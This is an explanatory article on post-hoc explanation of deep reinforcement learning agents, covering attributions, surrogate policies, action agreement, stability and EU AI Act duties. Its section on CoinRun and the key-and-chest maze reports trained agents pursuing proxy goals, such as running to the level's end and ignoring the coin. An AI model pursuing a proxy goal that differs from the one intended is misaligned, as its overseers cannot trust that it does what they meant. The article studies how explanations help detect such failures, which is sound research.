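# Post-hoc explanation of deep reinforcement learning policies: how fidelity and stability are tested

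## What is a post-hoc explanation of a reinforcement learning policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a score for the result. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the action, and its many learned weights are hard for a person to interpret. A post-hoc explanation is an account of the agent's behaviour that a separate method produces after training, without changing the agent. It might be a list of the inputs that mattered for one decision, or a short set of rules that imitates the agent in every situation.

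### The agent and its task

Lunar Lander is a small simulated game in which a spacecraft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and has to settle on a landing pad. The Farama Foundation's documentation, *Lunar Lander*, lists the eight numbers that the agent receives at every step: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical speed, angle, rate of rotation, and a yes-or-no value for each of the two legs that shows whether it is touching the ground. Together these numbers are the state, and each one is a state feature. The agent has four possible actions: fire the main engine, fire the left orientation engine, fire the right orientation engine, or do nothing.

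After each step the simulator returns a reward. A safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100. Each frame of main-engine fire takes away 0.3 points, and each frame of side-engine fire 0.03. The rest of the reward, which guides the craft towards the pad, is the change in a running score since the previous step. In Oleg Klimov's source file for the game, *lunar_lander.py*, this score falls with distance from the pad, speed and tilt, and rises by 10 for each leg on the ground. A lander that hovers still therefore earns nothing and loses points for fuel. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and it counts as solved if it earns at least 200 points.

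A task of this kind is formally called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a rule for rewards, and a discount factor, which the next paragraph explains. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Lunar Lander comes close to this because the eight numbers include speeds as well as positions. A single video frame is not enough because it does not show, for example, which way a ball is moving, so agents that play from the screen usually take in several consecutive frames.

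A policy, written π, is the function that maps a state to an action or to probabilities over actions. The agent's aim is a policy with a high return, which is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps ahead is worth 0.86 now (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Lunar Lander runs at 50 steps a second, so at the same γ, the 100 points for a safe touchdown four seconds away add only about 13 to the current return.

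### What the network outputs

The two most common designs for a deep reinforcement learning agent are the deep Q-network (DQN) and the actor-critic. A DQN takes in the state and outputs a number for each action, called the Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. An actor-critic agent has one output, the actor, that gives a probability for each action, and another, the critic, that estimates how good the current state is. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, a test suite for explainers, trained a three-layer DQN on Lunar Lander until its average score over the latest 100 episodes passed 220.

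The difference matters for explanation because an explainer has to account for some particular number, and the candidates mean different things. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the three main ones as follows, where E stands for the average over everything left to chance:

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | state s, action a now, policy π afterwards]

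V(s) = E[Q(s, a)], with the action a drawn from π

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the Q-value, the expected return of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. V(s) is the state value, the expected return of following the policy from s. A(s, a) is the advantage, or how much better action a is than the policy's average in that state. If an agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, V(s) equals that Q-value, so the chosen action has an advantage of zero and every other action has an advantage of zero or less.

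Some invented numbers for such an agent show why the subtraction is worth the trouble.

| Action | Q-value, level and slow above the pad | Advantage | Q-value, tilted and falling fast | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 117 | −3 | −60 | −40 |
| Fire left engine | 118 | −2 | −20 | 0 |
| Fire main engine | 120 | 0 | −50 | −30 |
| Fire right engine | 118 | −2 | −75 | −55 |

The main engine has a Q-value of 120 above the pad and −50 in the fall, a difference of 170 points. Of these, 140 come from the difference between the states, since being level and slow above a pad is good whatever the agent does next. Only 30 come from how firing the engine compares with the other actions in each state. Above the pad, the choice of action hardly matters, since even the worst one loses only 3 points. An explanation of the Q-value of 120 would therefore mostly explain why being above the pad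 is good, rather than why the agent fired the main engine there.

Real agents show the same imbalance to a greater degree. Wang and colleagues trained a variant of DQN on the Atari game Seaquest and found that the best action's Q-value exceeded the second best by about 0.04 on average, which is less than 0.3 percent of the average state value of about 15.

### Attributions and saliency maps

An attribution is a list of scores for how much each state feature contributed to some output of the agent. For a main-engine burn in Lunar Lander, vertical speed might get a high score, height a middling one and the leg contacts zero. When the features are pixels, a list of thousands of scores is too long to read, so researchers draw the scores over the image as a heat map, called a saliency map.

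Wang and colleagues drew two saliency maps for the racing game Enduro, from a network with separate branches for state value and advantage. They measured how strongly each branch's output responded to small changes in each pixel. The state-value map lit up on the score display and along the road, especially at the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map stayed mostly dark on an empty road, where steering left or right makes little difference, and lit up when a car was directly in front. Because one network can yield two quite different saliency maps, a map is hard to interpret unless it is labeled with the output it explains.

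Attributions are local explanations, meaning that each one explains a single decision in a single state. Other methods try to explain the whole policy, for instance by training a simpler model, called a surrogate policy, to imitate it.

### Explaining afterwards or building something readable

The alternative to post-hoc explanation is a policy that people can read directly. The Lunar Lander source file contains one, a landing rule that a programmer wrote by hand. It sets the target tilt to the horizontal speed plus half the horizontal position, and caps the result at 0.4 radians, about 23 degrees. Anyone who reads the rule can see why the lander tilts.

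Readable policies can also come from learning. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print one for Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley by pushing left, coasting or pushing right. With x for position and v for velocity, the policy is:

push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

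coast: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63

push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The car takes the action with the highest score. When it is standing still at x = −0.5, near the valley floor, the scores are 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so it pushes right. If it is rolling left at 0.02 at the same position, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left, the direction it is already moving. A reader can use a pocket calculator to reproduce every decision the policy makes.

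Kohler and colleagues got equations of this kind by fitting them to the behaviour of a trained neural network, so how the equations are classified depends on how they are used. They are a readable policy if they drive the car, but a post-hoc surrogate if the network drives and they are used to explain it. A surrogate may not match the network. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) separates the two groups on this basis and counts 54 works that learn an understandable policy directly and 34 that fit an understandable surrogate to an opaque one.

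A readable policy can sometimes replace the original network. Kohler and colleagues fitted roughly 40,000 small policies and found that more readable ones did not necessarily perform worse. The small policies almost always matched the original network on simple control tasks, but fell short on average on simulated robots and Atari games. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, point out that a policy must be not only explicit but also compact enough for a person to read and simulate, which a decision tree with thousands of branches is not. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that even the claim that a system is "inherently interpretable" needs checking. Their example is attention weights, which some language networks use to combine their inputs. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in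 explanation until later work cast doubt on that.

Post-hoc explainers do not change the trained policy, so they do not affect its performance. However, the explanation is separate from the policy and can be wrong.

### How an agent differs from an image classifier

Several of the best-known explainers were first built for classifiers, such as networks that label photographs. A classifier learns from examples that include the correct answers. In reinforcement learning, nobody gives the agent the correct action, the reward may arrive late, and the agent's actions affect the data it receives next (Bista, 2026, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

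Over an episode, a reinforcement learning policy's actions largely determine which states it encounters, whereas a classifier's label doesn't change the photograph it is given. A lander that fires its left engine, for example, faces a different state one step later. An explanation that holds in the states a policy encounters may fail in others. Kohler and colleagues met a version of this problem when they fitted small policies to imitate the original network. On control and robot tasks, imitators that learned only from states the original network had visited did worse than those that also learned from states they had reached through their own mistakes.

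Delayed consequences cause a different difficulty. A main-engine burn lowers the score by 0.3 points immediately, but the crash it prevents may be hundreds of frames away, so the features that determine the action may not be the ones that determine how the episode turns out. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that turns right at a junction because a road sign points right, although the left turn leads to the same destination by a route of equal length. The sign explains the turn but doesn't affect the distance driven. The paper therefore treats an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes as separate things to explain. A network's Q-value is a prediction, since it is an estimate of the return and possibly a poor one.

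There is also no known correct explanation to compare against. For a photograph of a dog, someone can outline the dog and check whether the saliency map falls inside the outline. No comparable record shows which of the eight numbers the policy should have based a burn on, and often several actions would have worked equally well.

### Fidelity, stability and plausibility

Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what the policy actually depends on. Many papers call it faithfulness, and Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) use the two words interchangeably in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. Suppose an attribution gives vertical speed the top score for a main-engine burn, but the network's decision depended only on height, so it would have fired at any vertical speed. The attribution then has low fidelity, even if it sounds sensible to a pilot. Fidelity does not depend on how good the policy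 is, so a faithful explanation of a bad policy shows bad reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that fidelity should be a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the network leaves something out and will be inaccurate for some inputs.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. If the lander moves slightly to the left and the network's outputs barely change, an attribution that ranked vertical speed first should not now rank leg contact first. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this requirement to an assumption that similar decisions on similar inputs rest on similar reasoning. They add that it is better suited to refuting an explainer than to vindicating one, since a single pair of inputs that violates it is enough for a refutation. The requirement is also weaker where the policy's choice of action changes abruptly. When two actions have nearly equal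 Q-values, as in Seaquest, a tiny change in the input can flip the choice, and a changed explanation may then be correct.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge fidelity by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues trained image classifiers with an added objective that pushed attributions towards the outline of the object. The attributions' average agreement with the outlines rose by up to 14 percentage points, but accuracy on images where misleading cues no longer predicted the label rose by at most 1.6 points, and the more plausible attributions were not reliably more faithful. Similarly, the Enduro maps look right because a human driver would also watch the car in front, but that resemblance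 is not by itself evidence that the network uses those pixels to steer.

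## Why explain a trained agent?

People ask for explanations of trained agents for at least five reasons, and an explanation that serves one may be useless for another. For example, an explanation may help a researcher find a fault but not help an end user judge how far to trust the agent (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025, *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*).

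| Purpose | Typical question | What the explanation has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Why did the agent do that just then? | The inputs behind one action, and behind the expected action that did not happen |
| Finding a proxy goal | What is the agent really pursuing? | The aim behind long stretches of behaviour |
| Deciding whether to deploy | How will it behave in situations that nobody has tested? | An overview of the policy, rare situations included |
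| Working alongside the agent | What will it do next, and why? | A short account that arrives in time to act on |
| Meeting legal duties | On what grounds did this decision go against me? | An account that a non-specialist can follow and contest |

### Debugging a game bot

The Chinese company NetEase uses reinforcement learning to train computer-controlled fighters, or bots, for its games. In its multiplayer fighting game Naraka: Bladepoint, expert players go straight from an attack called LeftAttack to a skill called ShengLong, but the bots tended to perform LeftAttack twice before ShengLong. Engineers usually deal with such a quirk by guessing at a cause, running an experiment and adjusting the training, often many times over. Training is slow, so every wrong guess wastes a lot of time.

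Xiong and colleagues at NetEase describe how an explainer shortened the search. The engineers ran repeated fights and recorded the state and action at every step. They then applied TabularSHAP, the team's own attribution method, to the recorded actions.

They began with a global analysis, which pools the scores from all the recorded fights to show what usually triggers ShengLong. The five largest factors were whether the skill was available, where the bot was in its combination of moves, whether it had plenty of health left, whether another skill called Shock was available, and whether the opponent was on the ground. These factors matched human intuition, which Xiong and colleagues took as a sign that the model was working normally overall. The match is evidence of the explanation's plausibility more than its fidelity, but it gave the engineers a reason to look for something peculiar to the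 faulty sequence.

The next stage was an analysis of one recorded episode, in which the bot performed LeftAttack at steps 10 and 11 and ShengLong at step 12. The engineers asked why the bot had not performed ShengLong at step 11. The main factor was the feature that records whether the skill is available, which was 0 (unavailable).

The engineers traced the zero to a bug in the programming interface. After an attack, the bot no longer registered as standing on the ground, so the interface marked ShengLong as unavailable when it should have been available. After they fixed the bug, the bots learned to go straight from LeftAttack to ShengLong. The policy's behavior had been reasonable given the false information, and an engineer who blamed the reward function could have used several training runs trying to fix the wrong problem.

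TabularSHAP's developers reported this case. It is a single success, with no count of failed searches and no comparison with engineers who worked without the tool. The zero was also visible in the recorded state, so the explainer helped by picking it out from the other features. Still, the diagnosis doesn't depend on trusting TabularSHAP, because the engineers found the bug in the interface and the behaviour changed when they removed it.

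An engineer debugging an agent needs an explanation that concerns a particular moment and uses features that can be traced back to the code. The explanation also has to cover the action that the agent did not take. Gyevnar and Towers suggest testing for this by asking people which change to the state would make the agent act differently. They also point out that an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, and a developer who reads an explanation of each may still miss the larger pattern.

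### Finding out that the agent has the wrong goal

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only points available. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

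Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. In new situations the agent keeps its skills but pursues a proxy, a goal that coincided with the intended one during training. Here the proxy was roughly "move right".

Training scores could not have revealed the problem. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so an agent that had learned to go to that end collected the same 10 points as one that had learned to go to the coin. The usual precaution of testing on new levels would not have helped either, as long as the program that generates the levels kept putting the coin at the end.

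Even on levels with a moved coin, an agent's score can be misleading without a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, trained an agent in the same way on 100,000 levels and found that it got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent mostly ran into the coin on its way past, and the paper suggests that its small lead may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

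The failure is easy to fix once a developer suspects that the coin's position in training caused it. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could cope with a coin anywhere in it. Developers want an explanation to make them suspect the coin's position before anyone has thought of moving the coin.

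Langosco and colleagues examined the agent's critic, which estimates the value of each state. On 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Yet an attribution map of the critic's output highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. Someone with only the map would have had reason to wonder about the wall, but not to rule out the coin.

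The critic was also a poor guide to the agent's actions. It gave its highest values to positions just in front of the end wall, which suggests that the goal was to reach the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. A perfectly faithful explanation of the critic would therefore have given the wrong goal for the actor, which chooses the moves.

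A proxy does not have to match the intended goal perfectly in training, either. In another of their games, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then was tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. There it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a proxy even in Pong, where agents relied on the position of the opponent's paddle.

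Picking up any one key looks reasonable, so an explanation of a single move would hardly reveal that the agent is pursuing keys as a goal. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how well different explanations convey an agent's goal in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained agents to play Ms. Pacman for four different rewards: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life quickly. They then asked 100 people to pick the agent's goal from an explanation, where guessing would score 25 percent. People scored 53.0 percent with videos of the agent's behaviour in similar situations and 34.9 percent with a forecast of its rewards. With explanations of the next action alone, they did about as well as by guessing, scoring 28.7 percent with a verbal description and 22.5 percent with a saliency map. A developer looking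 for an unknown proxy would have a harder task, because they would have no list of four goals to choose from.

### Deciding whether to deploy

Before release, someone has to judge whether a trained agent's decisions will match human expectations and comply with the law in situations the tests did not include. Explanations of individual decisions are hard to use for this because the agent makes so many decisions. Xiong and colleagues recorded 219,392 state-action pairs for Lunar Lander alone.

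A reviewer needs a shorter account that still covers the policy. Saulières describes methods that summarise a policy through selected sequences or critical states. These summaries give an overview of what the agent can do and can help a reviewer compare two candidates. The selection matters a great deal. Suppose two landers average 220 points, but one handles steep tilts badly and has rarely encountered any. A summary made only of typical landings would make the two look alike.

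### Working alongside the agent

A teammate has less time than a reviewer and usually wants to know about the next few seconds. Gyevnar and Towers illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent controls a soldier and a person controls a villager farming while skeletons attack. The agent tells the person that the soldier is about to cross a bridge because a skeleton is approaching from the south. The person can then move the villager closer to the soldier and keep farming.

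They propose judging such explanations by the team's score, the time it takes, and how often the partners get in each other's way. Since a team may score well without any explanation, the useful comparison is between teams that receive explanations and teams that don't.

### Legal duties

*Article 13* of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission) requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Article 86* (European Commission) gives people who are significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on an Annex III system the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision from the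 organisation that made it. That right took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so its practical effect before then is doubtful.

Neither article prescribes a kind of explainer or a test of fidelity. An attribution could supply only part of the explanation Article 86 requires, because the organisation must also explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure. The right also excludes many control systems. The law firm Steptoe notes that it does not cover safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These areas include the sort of control problem that suits reinforcement learning.

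### Which purposes need fidelity, and which need stability

An unfaithful explanation does the most harm when a developer is checking whether an agent has learned a proxy goal, because ordinary scores cannot reveal the error. If the explanation wrongly suggests that a CoinRun agent ignores the coin, the developer can move the coin and discover the mistake. The opposite error is more serious, because a developer who believes the agent is pursuing the coin has no reason to run that test and deploys the agent with the wrong goal. Instability matters less here, provided that the developer looks for a pattern across many states instead of relying on a single saliency map.

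A reviewer deciding whether to deploy an agent needs explanations that are both faithful and stable. Unfaithful explanations can hide the policy's reliance on a proxy from the reviewer, just as they can from the developer. The reviewer also sees only a small sample of states and has to assume that the policy works similarly in similar states. If explanations change sharply between nearly identical states while the policy's outputs do not, the sample is poor evidence about the states the reviewer has not seen.

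For a teammate, instability is probably worse than infidelity. A person who keeps getting different reasons for the same behaviour in the same situation cannot learn what to expect. An unfaithful explanation can still be tolerable if it predicts the agent's next move correctly. For example, if an explanation attributes a soldier's crossing of a bridge to a nearby skeleton, a villager can use it to follow the soldier towards the bridge, even if the skeleton is not the real reason. But the explanation will mislead the villager when the skeleton leaves and the soldier still crosses.

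Someone contesting a decision needs to know the actual reasons for it, so an unfaithful explanation defeats the purpose of Article 86. If explanations are unstable, two people with nearly the same facts and the same outcome would receive different reasons. The person affected sees only one explanation of one decision, so they can rarely detect either fault and may not challenge an explanation that is merely plausible.

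Of the five, debugging is the least affected by inaccurate or unstable explanations, at least when the engineer treats them as leads to check. NetEase's engineers could confirm the bug in the interface whether or not the attribution scores were accurate, and a false lead would have wasted their time. Because they were asking about one recorded step, it also mattered little whether the scores would have been similar in a slightly different state. Debugging loses this tolerance when nobody checks the explanations, for example when an engineer rewrites the reward function based on an attribution or lets explanations choose the states for further training.

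## Should an explanation cover one decision, one episode or the whole policy?

The right scope depends on the question. A local explanation can account for one puzzling action, and a global explanation covers the whole policy. Someone who asks why the agent lost a particular game needs an explanation of that episode.

To be faithful, an explanation of one decision must identify the inputs that the decision depended on. An explanation of an episode must identify the steps that determined its return, and an explanation of the whole policy must match the policy's actions across many states.

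### One decision

The small Mountain Car policy that Kohler and colleagues printed is a convenient example, because anyone can work out an attribution for it by hand. Subtracting the score for pushing left from the score for pushing right gives:

right − left = −1.732x + 39.067v − 0.521

The car prefers right to left when the result is positive. When it stands still at x = −0.5, position contributes +0.87, velocity contributes 0 and the constant contributes −0.52. The total is +0.35, so the car pushes right. An attribution for this decision would give position a score of 0.87 and velocity a score of zero. (These scores compare each feature with a baseline value of zero, the number that stands for the feature's absence. Another baseline would give other scores.)

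Now suppose the car is at the same position but rolling left at 0.02. Position still contributes +0.87, but velocity contributes −0.78, so the total falls to −0.44 and the car pushes left. Velocity, which scored zero in the first state, has reversed the decision. The first attribution was correct for its own state, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the policy ignores velocity.

A neural network makes this mistake even easier, because it can combine its inputs differently in different regions. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) used two rules to approximate another Mountain Car policy, which chooses how hard to accelerate. The acceleration is 0.8x + 0.4 in one region of states and 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 everywhere else, where x is the rescaled position and v is the rescaled velocity. In the first region, velocity has no effect on the action unless it changes enough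 for the other rule to apply.

Researchers usually test a local explanation by masking the features with high scores and measuring how much the policy's output changes. A good result in one state is only weak evidence that the same method explains the policy's decisions well in other states.

### A simpler policy that imitates the original

The most direct way to explain a whole policy is with a surrogate policy, usually a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted one to a Lunar Lander agent in *ReShap*. In one example, the lander has a vertical velocity of −0.58 and a rotation rate of −0.05. The tree checks whether vertical velocity is at most −0.05, then whether the rotation rate is at most 0.02, then whether vertical velocity is at most −0.1. All three answers are yes, so the tree's action is to fire the main engine.

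Qian and colleagues cut their printed trees down to three levels so that people could read them, but measured fidelity on the full trees. The fidelity scores therefore do not apply to the printed versions.

Many tree methods follow VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018. VIPER trains a tree on the original policy's actions and uses Q-values to give more weight to states where a wrong action would lose more reward. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues point out that each test in a VIPER tree uses a single feature, so the tree needs many tests to approximate a slanted boundary such as "fast for this height". They also note that VIPER needs Q-values, which some agents do not provide.

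Newer methods differ mainly in the states they use for training and the form of the surrogate. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, use very few states, chosen near the points where the policy switches from one action to another. They take states from 1,000 episodes and compute Shapley values, a type of attribution, for each. They group the states by the similarity of their attributions, with as many groups as there are actions. For every pair of groups, they select the state closest to the midpoint between the two centres.

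The original SILVER method inferred the right action for such a state from the groups, which works only when there are two actions. Qian and Zhao instead run the trained policy on the state and record its action. Ms. Pacman has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs, so the surrogate learns from 36 states. RoadRunner, another Atari game, has 18 actions and 153 pairs. However, states with similar attributions do not necessarily share an action, so a state halfway between two groups may be far from where the policy switches actions.

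ReShap drops this selection and trains on every state that the policy visited in 1,000 episodes. It uses Shapley values only to describe the result. Qian and colleagues compared trees with logistic and linear regression. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. Linear regression computes a single number and rounds it to the nearest action number, which makes little sense for most tasks. In Lunar Lander, action 1 is the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, so linear regression treats the main engine as halfway between the other two. The linear regression policies for that game earned between −258 and −1,471 percent of the original agents' returns.

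ORCAID is for policies whose actions are quantities, such as an amount of force. Its trees split on weighted sums of several features, so one split can capture a slanted boundary. Each branch ends in a small linear equation for the action instead of a fixed action. The method then merges neighbouring regions that one equation can cover, which is how it reduced the Mountain Car policy to two rules.

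### Action agreement and its blind spots

The usual measure of fidelity for a surrogate is action agreement, the share of states in which the surrogate and the original policy choose the same action:

F = (1/|S|) Σ 1{π̂(s) = π(s)}

Here S is the set of test states, |S| is the number of states in it, π is the original policy and π̂ is the surrogate. The term 1{…} equals 1 when the two actions match and 0 otherwise, and Σ adds these values over S.

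A high agreement score can mean little if the policy takes one action most of the time. Suppose a lander does nothing in ten states for every one in which it fires an engine. A surrogate that always does nothing agrees with it in 10 of every 11 states, or about 91 percent, yet gives no information about when the engine fires. Calculating agreement separately for each action and then averaging reveals this problem, because the surrogate scores 100 percent on doing nothing and zero on firing, for an average of 50 percent.

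Qian and colleagues found an extreme case in which one of their Ms. Pacman agents took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. The tree that imitated the agent always gave that action, so it matched the agent perfectly, and they rightly treated the result as uninformative.

Small error rates also add up over an episode. If a surrogate agrees with the policy in 98 percent of states and its errors are independent, the chance of 100 steps without a disagreement is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. At 78 percent agreement, the chance of even ten steps without one is about 8 percent. Real errors are not independent. They may cluster in a few difficult episodes, or one error may take the agent into unfamiliar states where more errors follow.

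Nor do all disagreements matter equally. In the invented Lunar Lander figures from earlier, the worst action above the pad costs 3 points, while the worst action in the tilted fall costs 55. Action agreement counts both as one error. This is the reason for VIPER's weighting by Q-values, and it helps explain why agreement and return can come apart, as they did in these four cases from the two studies:

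| Surrogate | Game and original agent | Action agreement | Return compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (Qian and colleagues) | Lunar Lander, DQN | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression (Qian and colleagues) | Lunar Lander, DQN | 73.0% | 198.4% |
| Logistic regression (Qian and Zhao) | Ms. Pacman, PPO | 82.9% | Noticeably lower |
| Decision tree (Qian and Zhao) | RoadRunner, DQN | 54.7% | Slightly higher |

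(PPO is a widely used algorithm for training actor-critic agents.)

Qian and colleagues respond by treating return as the main measure and agreement as a secondary one. That is reasonable if the surrogate will replace the original policy, but for explanation, agreement should come first. The logistic regression that earned almost twice the DQN's return lands better but doesn't match the DQN's behavior closely. Someone who studied it to understand the DQN could miss the faults that kept the DQN's score down.

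Action agreement does not work for continuous actions, because two forces will almost never be exactly equal. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues instead average the squared difference between the policy's action and the explanation's. Across nine control tasks, ORCAID and an older rule learner called Cubist generally had the lowest errors, and ORCAID's models were smaller. A low average error did not guarantee good performance. In a task where the agent balances two jointed rods on a cart, for example, small deviations in force can bring the rods down.

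### Which states to test

All of these scores depend on where the test states come from. The obvious source is recordings of the original policy, but these contain only states that the original policy reached. Suppose a surrogate policy controlling a lander fires the wrong engine once and tilts the lander further than the original ever did. The recordings contain no such state, so they can't be used to train the surrogate for it or to test what the surrogate does next.

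DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, addresses this by collecting data where the surrogate goes. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use it in three steps:

1. Run the current surrogate in the environment, and record what the original policy would have done in each state.
2. Add the states where the two actions differ significantly to the training data.
3. Retrain the surrogate on everything collected so far, and repeat until its performance stops improving or the two policies agree.

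ORCAID also changes the first batch of data. An agent visits some states, such as those near the start, far more often than others, so a surrogate trained on raw recordings would mostly fit those states. ORCAID groups similar states, samples evenly from the groups and adds a little random noise so that the surrogate also learns about nearby states.

ReShap trains only on states from the original policy's episodes. This may partly explain why its Lunar Lander tree matched 78 percent of the DQN's actions but kept less than half of its return. That explanation fits the earlier finding by Kohler and colleagues that imitators do better when they also train on states their own mistakes lead to.

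DAgger has a drawback for explanation, though, because a small tree has a limited number of branches, and any used to recover from the surrogate's own errors can't be used to describe what the original policy normally does. Agreement on the states the original policy visits shows how well the surrogate describes the agent's usual behaviour. A reviewer who cares about unusual situations also needs to know the agreement on the states the surrogate visits, which shows whether the description still holds outside that usual behaviour.

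### Selected states and averaged attributions

A global explanation can be a short video summary of an agent instead of a substitute policy. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, scores each state by the difference between its highest and lowest Q-values, then shows clips of the states with the largest differences. In the Lunar Lander example, the summary would show the tilted fall rather than the state above the pad.

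This selection favours moments when the choice of action matters, which is useful to a reviewer who would otherwise watch dozens of uneventful landings. But it depends on the agent's estimates: if the network wrongly predicts that every action in a dangerous state leads to a similar return, the difference is small and the state is left out of the summary. The summary also cannot include states that the agent never reached.

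Each clip is a true record of the agent's behaviour, so fidelity depends on whether the selected clips represent the policy. One possible test is whether someone who has seen the clips can predict the agent's actions in other states. The clips do not show which features caused the agent's actions.

A third option is to average local attributions over many states. Researchers usually take absolute values first so that positive and negative scores do not cancel. When Qian and colleagues did this for three Lunar Lander agents, vertical velocity ranked first for all three. Height ranked second for two agents and horizontal position for the other.

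Such an average quickly shows what a policy relies on overall, but it hides features that matter only rarely. Suppose leg contact scores 10 in 2 of every 100 steps and zero in the rest, while tilt scores 0.5 in every step. Leg contact averages 0.2 and ranks below tilt, although it matters far more at touchdown. Dropping the signs also removes the direction of each effect, so the average cannot show whether falling faster makes the agent more or less likely to fire an engine. Researchers cannot use it to predict an action, so they cannot test it for action agreement. Its fidelity depends on the local attributions and the states included in the average.

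### Finding the decisive steps of an episode

Some failures are hard to understand from either a single decision or a general description of the policy. A Pong agent that loses a point has made many moves, most of which did not affect the result. Episode-level explainers try to find the few steps that affected it, which an engineer can then examine with a local explanation.

One approach is to train a second model to predict an episode's result and see which steps the prediction relies on. *EDGE*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues, feeds each episode through a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then captures similarities between steps and between episodes, and reduces each step to a number. The last stage predicts the final reward from a weighted sum of these numbers, and the steps with large weights are the important ones.

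In the main version of EDGE, the weights are the same for every episode, so step 40 is equally important in all of them. That is a global explanation, and Guo and colleagues adapt it to a particular episode by also selecting steps that correlate strongly with the important ones. Yu, Guo and colleagues, in *AIRS*, argue that shared weights are too coarse for debugging an individual run. Their model predicts the final reward r as:

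r = θ(x₀)g(x₀) + θ(x₁)g(x₁) + … + θ(x_T)g(x_T) + b

Here xᵢ is a recurrent network's encoding of the episode up to step i, g is a network that reduces it to a number, and b is a constant. The weight θ(xᵢ) comes from another network, so it can differ from one episode to the next. Yu and colleagues applied AIRS to driving, malware modification, cryptocurrency mining and attacks on computer networks. They used it to find two bugs in the reward function of CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator for network attacks, and a Microsoft security team acknowledged the bugs.

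EDGE and AIRS need only recorded episodes and their rewards, not access to the policy's internals. However, a step can predict a result without having caused it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. Those steps predict the loss very well, but the decisive mistake may have come earlier, when the paddle moved out of position.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, look for causes by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones. If a random action at some step does not change the return, the step was unimportant. In Pong, an agent that has just hit the ball can move at random for a while without harm, but a random move just before the ball arrives will probably lose the point.

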